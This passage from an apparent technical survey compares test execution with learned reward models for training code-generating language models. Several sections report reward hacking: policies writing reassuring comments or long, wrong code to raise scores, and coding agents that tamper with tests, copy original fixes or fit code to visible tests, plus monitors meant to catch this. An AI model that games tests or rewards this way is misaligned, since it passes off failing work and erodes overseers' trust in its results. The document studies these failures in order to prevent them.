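| The same programs with misleading comments or other irrelevant changes | It responds to text that has no effect on how a program runs |

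CodeScaler's 87.9% and 79.8% belong in or near the first row. In the fourth row, newer problems may also be harder, so the developer should compare problems that the policy solves about equally often.

The olympiad set that Deng and colleagues assembled is a good model for the fourth row. Its problems are recent, and its programs come from both people and language models. The researchers chose programs with different structures so that minor variants of one solution would not fill the set. They reran every program on the official tests and kept only those that received their original scores. The set's range of wrong programs shows where a reward model's accuracy begins to fall.

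The test set's weakness is its small number of problems. If every problem had the same mix of two wrong programs for each correct one, the set would yield 5,100 pairs from only 39 problems. If accuracy varies between problems with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average accuracy has a margin of error of about nine points. That is precise enough to identify a reward model that performs no better than chance, but not to choose between two good ones.

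The dates of the training and test data also matter. Paul and colleagues trained Themis on commits from before March 2019 and tested it on commits from June 2019 or later. They also removed training examples whose request shared 13 consecutive words or symbols with a request in their benchmark. These steps separate the training pairs from the test pairs, but the language models Themis is built on date from 2025, and their pre-training data may include the test commits.

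For each test set, the developer should report pairwise accuracy within problems, top-1 accuracy and the share of the possible best-of-N gain that the reward model achieves. If a simple rule such as choosing the shortest program does nearly as well as the reward model, the model may have learned little about correctness. The reward model should also select better programs than the general reward model it started from, and better ones than greedy decoding produces.

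One test set should stay unused until the developer has chosen a reward model. If a developer compares ten reward models on one test set and reports the winner's score on the same set, the score will be too high, because part of the winner's lead is luck. Deng and colleagues avoided this by using 400 programs from 100 hard problems only to choose between versions of Arbiter, then measuring the chosen version on other problems.

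## Using the scores in reinforcement learning, compared with running the tests

Training a policy on a reward model's scores changes the programs that the reward model must score next. A developer who has tests for the training problems needs a good reason to take this risk, because a code reward model learns about correctness mainly from test results, and the developer could reward the policy with test results directly.

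### Why learn a reward when tests exist

A reward model can fill gaps in individual test suites. Suppose a developer has tests for 100 problems, and 90 of the suites include large inputs. On the other ten problems, slow programs pass and get the same test-execution reward as fast ones. Across all 100 problems, slow programs mostly lose to fast ones, so a reward model trained on the full set may give slow programs low scores on those ten problems too. This works only if the suites don't all have the same gap.

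A reward model also gives graded scores. When a policy writes eight programs for a hard problem and they all fail, an all-or-nothing test reward gives each of them 0, and the policy learns nothing from them. A reward model usually gives them eight different scores.

The effect of those differences depends on the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common choice, subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Four failed programs with scores of 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 therefore get weights of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if their scores were 0, 1, 2 and 3. These weights give the policy guidance that pass-or-fail results could not if the top program is the closest to a solution, but they train it to write reassuring comments if the program scored highest only because its comment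 was more reassuring.

Finally, a reward model can score programs for problems that have no tests. The benefit looks modest so far. When Zhu and colleagues trained a policy with CodeScaler, adding 20,000 such problems improved the policy by only about one point.

The main argument against a learned reward is that the policy can exploit its errors. In the pair-counting problem, program B fails a test with the list 3, 3, 3, but a reward model might still give it a high score because of a comment about handling repeated numbers. If such comments raise a few scores by chance, training makes the policy write more of them, and the reward model then has to judge programs unlike the ones it learned from. Tests have gaps too, but a program can exploit them only if it produces the right output for every tested input.

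### Three projects that compared the two rewards

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built CodeScaler, chose a learned reward for *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* because some of their training problems had few tests. They argued that raw pass-or-fail results would be noisy on such problems, and that a reward model trained on those results would be more robust. On two in-house sets of LeetCode problems, the policy trained with the reward model clearly outperformed the one trained with raw results. The evidence is a single chart, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the in-house problems.

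Zeng and colleagues trained three starting policies with each reward, using AceCodeRM-7B as the learned reward and all-or-nothing test results as the alternative. Zhu and colleagues made six comparisons with CodeScaler, training two policies on each of three sets of problems. The table gives average benchmark results. The two projects used different benchmarks, so only results in the same row are comparable.

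| Starting policy | Training problems | Before training | Test reward | Learned reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AceCode-87K | 49.6 | 50.9 | 51.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | AceCode-87K | 55.2 | 55.9 | 55.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | AceCode-87K | 44.4 | 52.3 | 49.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepCoder | 24.96 | 37.01 | 38.56 | +1.55 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | DeepCoder | 31.79 | 39.12 | 43.35 | +4.23 |
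| Qwen3-8B-Base | KodCode | 24.96 | 33.54 | 35.26 | +1.72 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | KodCode | 31.79 | 37.73 | 39.44 | +1.71 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | rStar-Coder | 24.96 | 35.43 | 36.07 | +0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | rStar-Coder | 31.79 | 38.42 | 40.60 | +2.18 |

AceCodeRM did worst when used to train a base model, which has not yet learned to follow instructions. Its effect differed between easy and hard benchmarks, which the average doesn't show. On HumanEval's short exercises, AceCodeRM raised the model's score from 61.6 to 83.5, almost as high as the 84.1 it reached with the test reward. On the harder LiveCodeBench, AceCodeRM lowered the score from 28.7 to 25.7, while the test reward left it almost unchanged at 28.5. Zeng and colleagues suspect reward hacking.

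CodeScaler's success does not extend to reward models in general. Zhu and colleagues also trained policies on the DeepCoder problems with two other reward models, and both led to lower averages than running the tests, at both policy sizes. With Skywork, the general reward model from which they had built CodeScaler, the 8B policy averaged 29.33 and the 14B policy averaged 35.08. With AceCodeRM-7B, the averages were 33.19 and 38.17.

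The 14B policy trained with AceCodeRM fell behind mainly on Codeforces problems, where it scored 13.35, compared with 20.79 for the policy trained with tests. On MBPP's short exercises it scored 81.22, nearly six points more than with tests. AceCodeRM was trained on questions that a language model had adapted from ordinary coding exercises, which may be why it worked better for exercises than for contest problems.

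### Why the results disagree

The results don't fit the explanation that a learned reward helps mainly by compensating for weak tests, because its advantage isn't largest where the tests are weakest. AceCode-87K has model-written tests, yet the test reward gave better results than the learned reward for two of the three starting policies. CodeScaler's largest advantage, 4.23 points, came with DeepCoder's verified tests. Weak tests may explain the DeepSeek result, but not the other two.

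The source of the training programs fits the evidence better. AceCodeRM-7B was trained on programs from the finished Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. CodeScaler was trained on programs that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote during 150 steps of reinforcement learning, so its data included the changes in a base model's code during training. An exact match between the policy and the model that wrote the programs does not seem essential, though. AceCodeRM did slightly worse than tests with the policy that had supplied its programs, and CodeScaler helped the 14B policy more than the 8B one.

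CodeScaler also started with an advantage over AceCodeRM, because it was trained from Skywork, a reward model that had already learned from 26 million general preference pairs. CodeScaler's reward therefore reflects those preferences as well as test results, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of replacing test results with a model trained on them. The general preference data was not enough by itself, since Skywork produced the weakest policies of the three reward models. Training a version of CodeScaler from an ordinary language model would show how much that data contributed.

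CodeScaler may also have benefited from training on the same DeepCoder problems as the policy. Its training data included labelled programs for many of these problems, so it may have scored new attempts at them unusually accurately. The KodCode and rStar-Coder runs mostly avoid this overlap, and the learned reward still did better in all four comparisons.

But those runs compare CodeScaler, which was trained using DeepCoder's verified tests, with weaker model-written tests. A developer who already has DeepCoder's tests could train the policy on them directly. Doing so gave the 8B policy a score of 37.01, better than CodeScaler's result on either KodCode or rStar-Coder, but gave the 14B policy 39.12, slightly worse than CodeScaler's result on either dataset.

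The comparison also leaves out some of the computing time CodeScaler needs. Its training pairs came from an earlier 250-step run with test rewards, and the policies in the table then trained for 250 steps of their own. A fairer comparison would give training with test rewards the same extra computing time. Gaps of one or two points between training runs can be due to chance, so only the 4.23-point gain is large enough to stand out without repeated runs.

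### CodeScaler's safeguards

When a policy's answer contains broken code, running the tests exposes it automatically. A reward model can give a high score to code that looks plausible but cannot run. Zhu and colleagues therefore process each answer in three steps:

1. The software looks for a single block of code in the answer. If it finds several fragments, as often happens early in training, it discards them all.

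2. It parses the code without running it. This catches a missing bracket, but not a crash or a wrong algorithm.

3. A program that passes both checks earns a reward of ln(1 + e^score), where the score comes from CodeScaler. Any other answer earns 0.

The formula is necessary because a reward model's raw scores can be negative. If a working but poor program scored −2 and broken code earned 0, the policy would learn to write broken code. The formula makes the reward for every valid program positive:

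| Raw score | Reward |
|---|---|
| −15 | 0.0000003 |
| −2 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 4.02 |
| 11 | 11.00 |

The formula barely changes high scores but shrinks negative ones towards zero. A correct program for the wrong problem, which scores about −15 on average, therefore gets almost the same reward as broken code. The formula keeps valid programs in the same order, so it cannot correct mistakes in CodeScaler's ranking.

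CodeScaler's 8B policy beat the one trained with plain Skywork by 9.2 points. The safeguards account for about 2.7 of those points, and training the reward model on code pairs accounts for the rest. Zhu and colleagues also kept the usual penalty for drifting far from the starting policy, which some recent projects leave out, and found that it made training with a reward model more stable.

Training collapsed when the researchers used Skywork to train a policy on the larger set of 44,000 problems. The policy's answers became extremely long and Skywork's scores for them dropped rapidly, whereas in ordinary reward hacking scores rise while the work gets no better. The researchers therefore reported the policy's best result from before the collapse, an average of 30.98. With AceCodeRM, training did not collapse, but the policy's performance declined throughout the run.

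### DeepSeek's change of approach

Within a year of choosing a learned reward for its coding model, DeepSeek had stopped using one for code. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems with fixed rules, such as whether a program passed its tests. The researchers avoided neural reward models on these tasks because they had observed that such models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining the models takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

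The published example involves a different kind of reward model, trained to predict which of two answers was more helpful. The training data was 66,000 pairs of answers to questions that did not require reasoning, and another language model had judged the pairs. As the policy trained with this reward model, its reward rose while its results on Codeforces problems fell. The team therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. This shows that rewarding one quality can damage another, but it is weak evidence about a reward model trained on code that passes or fails.

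CodeScaler may have avoided the problem because its training runs were short. The longest lasted 650 steps, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only with rule-based rewards, ran for 10,400. A longer run gives a policy more chances to find errors in a reward, so CodeScaler's results do not show whether a learned reward would remain reliable over a run as long as DeepSeek's.

Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, call test execution the dominant reward in recent practice. Masud and colleagues, who surveyed more than 50 papers published up to December 2025, recommend basing the reward on execution whenever tests are available. They would use learned preferences only for secondary goals, and preferably only on programs that pass the tests.

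### Rewarding reasoning only when the code passes

ReCode, a method by Fan and colleagues, follows this pattern. Its reward model assigns a score from 0 to 1 to the reasoning that precedes a program. The policy receives 1 point for the correct format. It receives another point and the reasoning score only if the program passes every test.

Suppose one program fails after polished reasoning that scores 0.9, and another passes after poor reasoning that scores 0.2. Under ReCode, their rewards are 1.0 and 2.2. If the developer simply added all three rewards, the totals would be 1.9 and 2.2, and the correct program's lead would shrink from 1.2 to 0.3. With simple addition, if every program in a group failed, the model could increase its reward only by writing reasoning that scores higher.

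When Fan and colleagues simply added the reasoning score to the test reward, the reasoning score rose to nearly 1.0 within the first 50 steps while the policy's results on coding problems stopped improving. They also tried multiplying the reasoning score by the program's pass ratio, so a program passing 90% of its tests kept 90% of the score. This worked better than addition but not as well as requiring a full pass.

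The full ReCode method raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average from 50.4 to 58.5, while a reward covering only format and tests raised it to 54.9. Part of the gain may come from easy problems, where every program in a group passes. A test reward then gives the policy nothing to learn from, but the reasoning scores still differ. ReCode still needs tests, and a wrong program that passes them also receives the reasoning reward.

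### When the policy exploits the tests

A test reward can also go wrong, especially when the policy is an agent editing a whole software project. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes agents that earned rewards by finding the original fix, changing the tests or fitting their code to the tests they could see. After the researchers closed off many of these shortcuts, attempts that tampered with the tests succeeded 47% of the time, compared with about 60% for all attempts. Contest problems offer fewer shortcuts because the policy submits only a program and the tests can stay out of its reach.

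The policy can still gain reward from gaps in the tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured this effect by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards from two test suites. One suite contained the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other contained about 105 generated tests per exercise. Both versions trained on 250 MBPP exercises for 400 steps, and Zhang repeated each run five times.

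On exercises outside the training set, the policies trained with more tests did only 0.20 percentage points better. The 90% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.74 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. Zhang also examined 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the larger suite. About 48% were wrong, and most of the rest had failed because of problems with the tests.

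The share of these programs did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the mistakes that the tests rewarded, so the policy had apparently not learned to exploit the tests. This result comes from a short training run of a small model on short exercises. In the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, where the policy earned the reward by passing two simple tests, training did make its mistakes harder for people to find.

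Errors in tests are more dangerous than random errors in a reward, because a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang cites research in which training tolerated random errors in up to 15% of rewards, and separate arithmetic experiments in which systematic false positives made performance level off below its best or collapse.

Adding tests helps only if the new tests are correct. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), researchers asked a language model to write tests that would block known wrong solutions. Nearly 62% of these tests rejected the correct solution. A language model judged that seven vulnerable tasks were now safe, but running the tests showed that only one was. A developer should therefore run every new test on a correct program and on the wrong program it is meant to catch.

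A reward model can also catch errors that a few visible tests miss. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) describes a system in which several language models search for a solution by writing and improving programs. Some programs pass the public tests but fail the hidden ones, so the researchers trained a reward model to predict results on the hidden tests. The system applies it to programs that have already passed the public tests.

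### Training without existing tests

If no tests exist, a language model can write them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced *CURE*, the method that Zhu and colleagues compared with CodeScaler for best-of-N. The paper reports training a 14-billion-parameter policy with rewards for passing tests written by a 4-billion-parameter model. The policy improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. The developer still has to run every program, but does not need a test suite for each problem.

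Rishubi's *CodeRM-NT* describes a reward model that needs no tests, even for its own training. (It is unrelated to CodeRM-8B, which writes tests.) Its training scores come from a search over possible solutions, with a language model as judge. Across five policies, average benchmark results were 0.1 to 1.0 points higher with this reward than with model-written tests. The gains are small, and the comparison does not include contest tests.

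Another approach rewards programs for agreeing with one another. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation*, had a policy write test inputs without expected outputs. They ran a group of its programs on these inputs and scored each by how often it gave the most common output. If five of eight programs for the pair-counting problem shared program B's mistake, the three correct programs would lose credit on the list 3, 3, 3.

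Low scores were much more informative than high ones. For Qwen3-4B, 92% of programs that scored 0.5 or less were wrong, but so were 44% of those with a perfect score. When Xu and colleagues used the score directly as a reward, the policy's single-attempt success rate on LiveCodeBench rose from 26.0% to 27.8%, but its chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts fell from 34.4% to 30.9%. The policy had learned to write more similar programs, including ones with shared mistakes.

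The researchers then stopped rewarding agreement. In each group, they ignored the higher-scoring half of the programs and trained the policy to make the lower-scoring half less likely. They also penalized the policy if its choices became too random. The two success rates rose to 36.7% and 46.3%. The policy had trained on the LiveCodeBench problem statements, but its single-attempt average on three other benchmarks also rose, from 13.8% to 25.4%.

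The simplest alternative is static checking, which looks for faults in code without running it. Ouyang and colleagues compared it with test rewards on harder questions from AceCode-87K. Static checking raised the LiveCodeBench results of all four models they trained, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, while the test reward raised the results of only two. It also cut training time by up to half for some models. But static checking could not distinguish program A from program B, since both are valid code. It is therefore better suited to catching careless errors than to teaching a policy to solve contest problems.

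### Signs of failure during training

The average score from the reward model is a poor guide to progress. In CodeScaler's run with the 8B policy, it rose from 1.73 to 8.82 over 200 steps, but it could have risen the same way if the policy had been exploiting the reward model's errors. A developer needs a separate set of problems with strong tests that are never used for rewards. Zhu and colleagues evaluated their 650-step run every 50 steps, and the policy's success rate kept rising with its score. If the score rises while the success rate stalls or falls, the developer should stop the run. When the reward comes from running tests, the equivalent warning is a growing gap between results on the training tests and results on a stronger suite.

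The developer should look at each benchmark separately, because the average score can rise while the score on the hardest benchmark falls, as happened when Zeng and colleagues trained the base model with AceCodeRM. Measuring success within 16 attempts, as well as in a single attempt, can reveal that a policy has become more reliable on familiar problems but no longer generates solutions that use different methods.

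Changes in the code itself can give an earlier warning. With CodeScaler, the share of invalid answers first rose to 30–37%, then fell by step 250 to about 7% for the 8B policy and 1.3% for the 14B policy. A share that keeps rising suggests the policy is not learning from the safeguards. A sudden increase in answer length is also worth watching for, because it accompanied Skywork's collapse.

Length can also point to a bias in the reward model. Wrong programs that CodeScaler scored highest in their group were on average 28% longer than correct programs that scored highest in other groups. Some of this difference may arise because harder problems lead to longer programs and more mistakes. But CodeScaler also scored a longer, wrong program above a correct one for the same problem, which asked for the fewest swaps needed to move all the black balls in a row to the right. The correct program had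 278 characters and scored 3.97. The wrong one, which moved the black balls to the left, had 661 characters, with a comment explaining almost every step, and scored 7.53.

Developers can find such cases by regularly running strong tests on the policy's highest-scoring programs and reading the ones that fail. If the failures share a feature, such as long comments, they can pair the failed programs with correct ones for the same problems and retrain the reward model on these pairs before continuing.

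## What contest results do not say about code

A reward model that predicted every contest verdict correctly would still measure only whether a program gives the right output within its time and memory limits. Little else matters for a contest program, because it usually fits in one file, the problem statement defines its input and output exactly, and nobody uses it after judging. Other software may stay in use for years, and its developers have to read and change their colleagues' code, protect it from hostile input and work out what vague requests mean.

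### Two accepted programs

Suppose the input to the pair-counting problem is one line containing the target followed by the list. These two programs use the same method as program A, and both are correct.

```python
# Program E
t, *a = eval(input().replace(" ", ",") + ",")
d = {}; r = 0
for x in a: r += d.get(t - x, 0); d[x] = d.get(x, 0) + 1
print(r)
```

```python
# Program F
from collections import Counter

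def count_pairs(numbers, target):
    """Count the pairs of numbers that add up to target."""
    seen = Counter()
    total = 0
    for number in numbers:
        total += seen[target - number]
        seen[number] += 1
    return total

target, *numbers = map(int, input().split())
print(count_pairs(numbers, target))
```

An ICPC judge accepts both programs, so strict pass labels produce no preference pair. If E ran faster, a ranking by running time would label it better.

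A code reviewer would choose F. Its names explain what it does, and other developers can test `count_pairs` separately or use it elsewhere. E has a serious security flaw because `eval` runs whatever text it receives as Python code. Contest organisers supply only numbers, but a visitor to a website could send a command that deletes files.

Contest results also contain little information about unclear requests, because organisers try to remove ambiguity from the problems before the contest. *The Verification Horizon*, by the developers of the Qwen language models, studied software engineers at their company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model labelled the engineers' reactions and attributed 56.6% of the negative ones to errors in carrying out the task and 21.1% to misunderstood requests. If tests are based on the same misunderstanding as the code, they won't catch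 the error.

The engineers rarely praised good work. Of their reactions, 3.5% were positive, 20.0% were negative and the rest were neutral. A developer who collects preferences from ordinary use will therefore find many more complaints than approvals.

### Training on several criteria

Paul and colleagues built Themis to score code on running time, memory use, readability and security as well as correctness. Only about 16% of its 354,000 code pairs come from contest and LeetCode collections. The largest source is GitHub, with 126,586 pairs. Each GitHub pair is the same file before and after a *commit*, a saved change to a project's code.

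The researchers selected the commits in several steps:

1. They collected about 28 million commits that each changed a single file in an openly licensed project. About 3 million of these belonged to merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project has accepted.
2. They searched for phrases such as "dead code" and "memory leak" to find examples for each criterion, then trained classifiers on the examples to find more.
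3. They kept changes that nobody had later reversed, from projects with at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues.
4. Several language models rated how much each change improved the chosen quality and whether it also did other things. The researchers dropped changes with mixed or unclear purposes.
5. A language model wrote a request that could have led to either version of the file.

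Themis takes a written criterion as input, along with the request and the program. The readability criterion includes clear names, consistent formatting and useful comments, while the security criterion includes checking input. The score depends on all the text the network receives, so one program can get different scores under different criteria. Program E should score well for correctness and badly for security.

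During training, 65% of the examples included a single criterion, 20% included a list of all the criteria and 15% included none. The 8-billion-parameter model was right on 89.8% of the benchmark's pairs when given the relevant criterion and 88.2% when given the whole list. A version trained without written criteria scored 87.9%, so the criteria helped, but most of the accuracy came from the training pairs.

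The choice of pairs made a much larger difference. The table compares the full 8-billion-parameter model with a version trained only on correctness pairs. It also includes CodeScaler and its starting point, Skywork.

| Quality judged | Themis, correctness pairs only | Themis, all pairs | CodeScaler-8B | Skywork-V2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90.3% | 91.8% | 87.4% | 87.3% |
| Running time | 58.8% | 83.7% | 61.3% | 64.6% |
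| Memory use | 70.1% | 92.0% | 72.3% | 71.6% |
| Readability | 62.3% | 86.1% | 73.5% | 75.1% |

The model trained only on correctness pairs judged security with about 75% accuracy, compared with 93% for the model trained on all pairs. It was nearly as good as the full model at judging correctness, but not much better than guessing at judging running time or readability.

Most of the correctness pairs in this experiment came from sources other than contests, so the result applies to correctness labels in general. Contest archives can supply the missing labels for running time and memory, as they did for PIE and ECCO, but they have no labels for readability or security.

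A version trained only on readability pairs got just 71.1% of the readability comparisons right. Paul and colleagues conclude that learning one quality helps a model judge the others. But the full training set is also much larger, so part of the improvement may come from having more data.

### Whether a merged commit is a human preference

A merged commit shows that a developer thought the change was worth making, that the project accepted it and that nobody reversed it. But no one compared the two files as answers to the request in the training data, because a language model wrote that request afterwards. The people who accepted the change could also see the rest of the project and knew its conventions, whereas the reward model is given only one file.

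The newer file is always the preferred one, so a reward model could learn to favour anything that tends to accumulate as code ages, such as extra checks, whether or not it helps. Filtering the data by language models' ratings may also remove changes that people liked but the models rated poorly. In the study by He, Shan and colleagues, leading language models' readability ratings agreed only weakly with students' ratings.

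The benchmark results suggest that this selection matters. Of the benchmark's 1,499 readability pairs, 1,371 come from the same commit pipeline as Themis's training data. The other 128 come from an older benchmark, NoFunEval, and contain maintainability fixes confirmed by CodeQL, a tool that analyses code without running it.

| Reward model | Pairs from the Themis pipeline | NoFunEval pairs |
|---|---|---|
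| Themis-RM 8B | 88.4% | 60.9% |
| CodeScaler-8B | 75.0% | 57.0% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 77.0% | 54.7% |

On readability, Themis leads CodeScaler by 13 points on pairs from its own pipeline but by only 4 on the NoFunEval pairs, where each score has a margin of error of more than 8 points. Most of this lead may therefore come from learning what that pipeline selects for. Themis's advantage on security is more convincing. On 173 security pairs from CodePrefBench, it scored 94.8% and CodeScaler 63.0%, although Themis's training data also included security fixes written by language models.

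A merged commit is weaker evidence of a preference than a person's direct comparison, but much cheaper to collect. Researchers could measure how much weaker by asking developers to compare a sample of the file pairs without telling them which file is newer.

### Does contest training transfer?

CodeScaler scores higher than Skywork on the chat and mathematics sections of RM-Bench. This suggests that learning to judge code from contest results improves a reward model's judgement in general, as Zhu and colleagues conclude.

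RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle errors and whether presentation affects its scores. CodeScaler's gain over Skywork was 4.8 points on the hardest comparisons, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, but only 0.7 points on the easiest. Training on contest pairs may make a reward model's scores depend more on errors and less on presentation, which would help it judge chat answers too.

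Other benchmarks show less improvement. Paul and colleagues compared the same two models on three general benchmarks. CodeScaler scored slightly lower than Skywork on two versions of RewardBench (94.7% against 94.8%, and 76.5% against 76.9%) but higher on JudgeBench (70.1% against 67.9%), where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. CodeScaler was also slightly less accurate than Skywork on readability and running time, as the first table shows. Contest training therefore seems to help a model find errors, but not judge what people find readable.

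CodeScaler got much of its general ability from Skywork, which had been trained on general preferences. AceCodeRM-7B, which had no such training, scored 66.7% on RM-Bench's chat comparisons, compared with 83.0% for CodeScaler. The two also started from different language models, so the preference data may not explain the whole gap.

Skywork also accounts for most of the apparent transfer between programming languages. Zhu and colleagues used both reward models to choose the best of eight programs on HumanEval-X, a set of exercises in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. Averaged over the five languages, a single program was correct 26.3% of the time. Choosing with Skywork raised this to 30.0%, and with CodeScaler to 30.7%. CodeScaler's largest lead over Skywork was 1.9 percentage points, in Java, and the two tied in JavaScript.

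### Tasks on whole repositories

Coding agents often work on a *repository*, the complete set of files in a project. An agent reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, and the record of those steps is a *trajectory*. The usual benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks based on real problems reported on GitHub. To judge an agent's changes, the benchmark runs tests from the project, including some that failed before the original fix and passed after it.

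Running these tests requires a working copy of the project and its environment, so each result takes much longer to get than a contest verdict. The tests were also written for a particular change to the project, and they may not match the request given to the agent. *The Verification Horizon* describes requests that depend on private Slack discussions and tests that pass only if the code repeats the original programmer's spelling mistakes.

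The Qwen researchers built a language-model judge to find such tasks. It recognised clear requests with an F1 score of up to 95%, but its best score for checking whether the tests matched the request was 81%. Tasks that the policy never solved were much more likely to be faulty. A developer who selects the hardest repository tasks for training may therefore select many broken ones.

#### SWE-RM

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a reward model that judges a trajectory without running the tests. It reads the whole trajectory and estimates the probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" to whether the agent solved the task. Its score is:

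score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The reward model SWE-RM was trained on labels from tests run on trajectories by Qwen3-Coder and Claude models. Compared with taking a single attempt at each task, using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts raised the share of tasks solved from 51.6% to 62.0% for Qwen3-Coder-Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. Two earlier reward models, from the SWE-Gym and DeepSWE projects, reached only 65.4% and 66.2% with Qwen3-Coder-Max, less than a single attempt.

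Only 12.5% of the trajectories fit in full within a reward model's limit of about 32,000 tokens. When the limit was raised to 256,000, all of them fit, and the best-of-32 result rose from 67.4% to 74.4%. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, results sometimes fell as the number of attempts grew, because a single wrong attempt with a very high score could be selected over correct ones.

Shum and colleagues also found that how well a reward model chose among attempts did not predict how well it worked as a training reward. Two early versions improved best-of-N results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. In reinforcement learning, one produced steady progress and the other made training collapse. The successful version separated solved from unsolved attempts more reliably across the whole range of scores. It was also better *calibrated*, meaning its scores were closer to the actual success rates. If a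 well-calibrated model gives many attempts a score of 0.9, about 90% of them are correct.

#### A retest with newer agents

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested SWE-RM and several alternatives with two newer models on the same 500 tasks. Each method chose one of eight attempts.

| Method | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.6% | 64.5% |
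| Checklist based on user feedback | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| OpenHands Critic, best setting | 60.4% | 64.6% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Checklist written for each task | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| CER, best setting | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

SWE-RM achieved 17% of the possible gain over random choice for Nemotron and 22% for Qwen. Its gains of about three points were much smaller than those Shum and colleagues reported, partly because it chose from only eight attempts instead of 32. Yao and colleagues also point out that SWE-RM was trained mainly on Qwen3-Coder's trajectories. Reward models for repository tasks, like those for contest problems, may work less well on programs from policies not represented in their training data.

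OpenHands Critic, another trained reward model, can also score unfinished attempts. The other methods use a language model as a judge. The model writes a checklist for each task by first looking at summaries of all the attempts and then writing criteria that distinguish them. CER, the researchers' own method, adds lessons from earlier tasks whose test results are known. It scores attempts before they finish and continues the most promising ones.

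The checklist based on user feedback did no better than random choice. Yao and colleagues suggest that such checklists are too coarse to distinguish similar attempts. Users may also care about things the tests don't measure, in which case the checklist might still identify work that users like.

### Combining tests with preferences

To improve qualities that tests do not measure, a developer can reward the policy both for passing tests and for scoring well with a reward model. The safest arrangement is to count the reward model's score only when the code is correct, as ReCode does.

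Suppose a failing program gets a reward of 0 and a passing program gets 1 plus a readability score from 0 to 1. Program B gets 0 despite its neat code because its answers are wrong. Programs E and F both pass, but F gets a higher reward because it is easier to read.

Researchers have tested several combinations, though mostly with scores for qualities other than readability:

| Combination | Result without the added signal | Result with it |
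|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score, only if the program passes (ReCode) | 54.9 | 58.5 |
| SWE-RM's score added to the test result | 51.8% | 54.8% |
| Test result with a penalty for suspicious behaviour (*The Verification Horizon*) | 40.2% | 60.5% |

These results come from different policies and benchmarks, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

SWE-RM gives a successful attempt a reward of 1 plus the reward model's score, a completed but unsuccessful attempt the score alone, and an unfinished attempt the score minus 0.5. Because the score is between 0 and 1, a failed attempt can never receive more than a successful one. Failed attempts can still receive different rewards, so the policy can learn even when every attempt fails. SWE-RM's score predicts the test result, so it conflicts less with the tests than ReCode's reasoning score, for which simple addition worked badly. The quality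 of the reward model still matters. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the policy scored 32.5 when trained with the combined reward, 30.0 with tests alone, and 15.0 with a poorly calibrated reward model alone.

The penalty in the table's last row discourages an agent from looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. A monitor checks each trajectory and reduces the reward when it detects such behaviour. The percentages count only successes that the monitor did not flag. Because the researchers used the same monitor for training and measurement, some of the improvement could come from shortcuts that it misses.

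A reward can also be conditional on speed. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents repeatedly build on their own earlier code. For optimisation tasks, an agent earns 1 if its code is correct and its speed-up exceeds the reference solution's, and 0 otherwise. For other tasks, most of the tests also check that earlier features still work. These multi-step tasks could provide indirect evidence about maintainability, because code that is hard to change should cause more failures in later steps.

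#### When every program passes

The policy can still exploit the preference score among programs that pass, even if only correct programs receive it. Giving the score a small weight may not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group consists of four passing programs with readability scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, multiplying these scores by 0.1 before adding them to the test reward doesn't change the programs' advantages.

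The smaller factor limits the effect of readability when some programs fail, because the difference between passing and failing is then much larger. But as a policy improves, more groups contain only passing programs, and the preference score has more influence on training. One remedy is to subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation, as Yao and colleagues did when they trained a policy with CER. In the example, the weights would then range only from −0.03 to 0.03.

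#### When tests cannot decide

Some code cannot be tested this way. Masud and colleagues note that code completions are often fragments that do not run on their own, and recommend comparing them with reference code or using learned preferences. Web pages run, but a test cannot easily check whether a page looks good. BigCodeArena collected votes on such cases from people who had seen what the code produced.

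The Qwen researchers built an automatic judge for web pages that clicks buttons, fills in forms and scrolls, then scores the results against a checklist. When the training reward came from a judge that was given only code and screenshots, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. This did not happen with the interactive judge. The researchers also used the interactive judge to select the best of four pages for further training, and the policy's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

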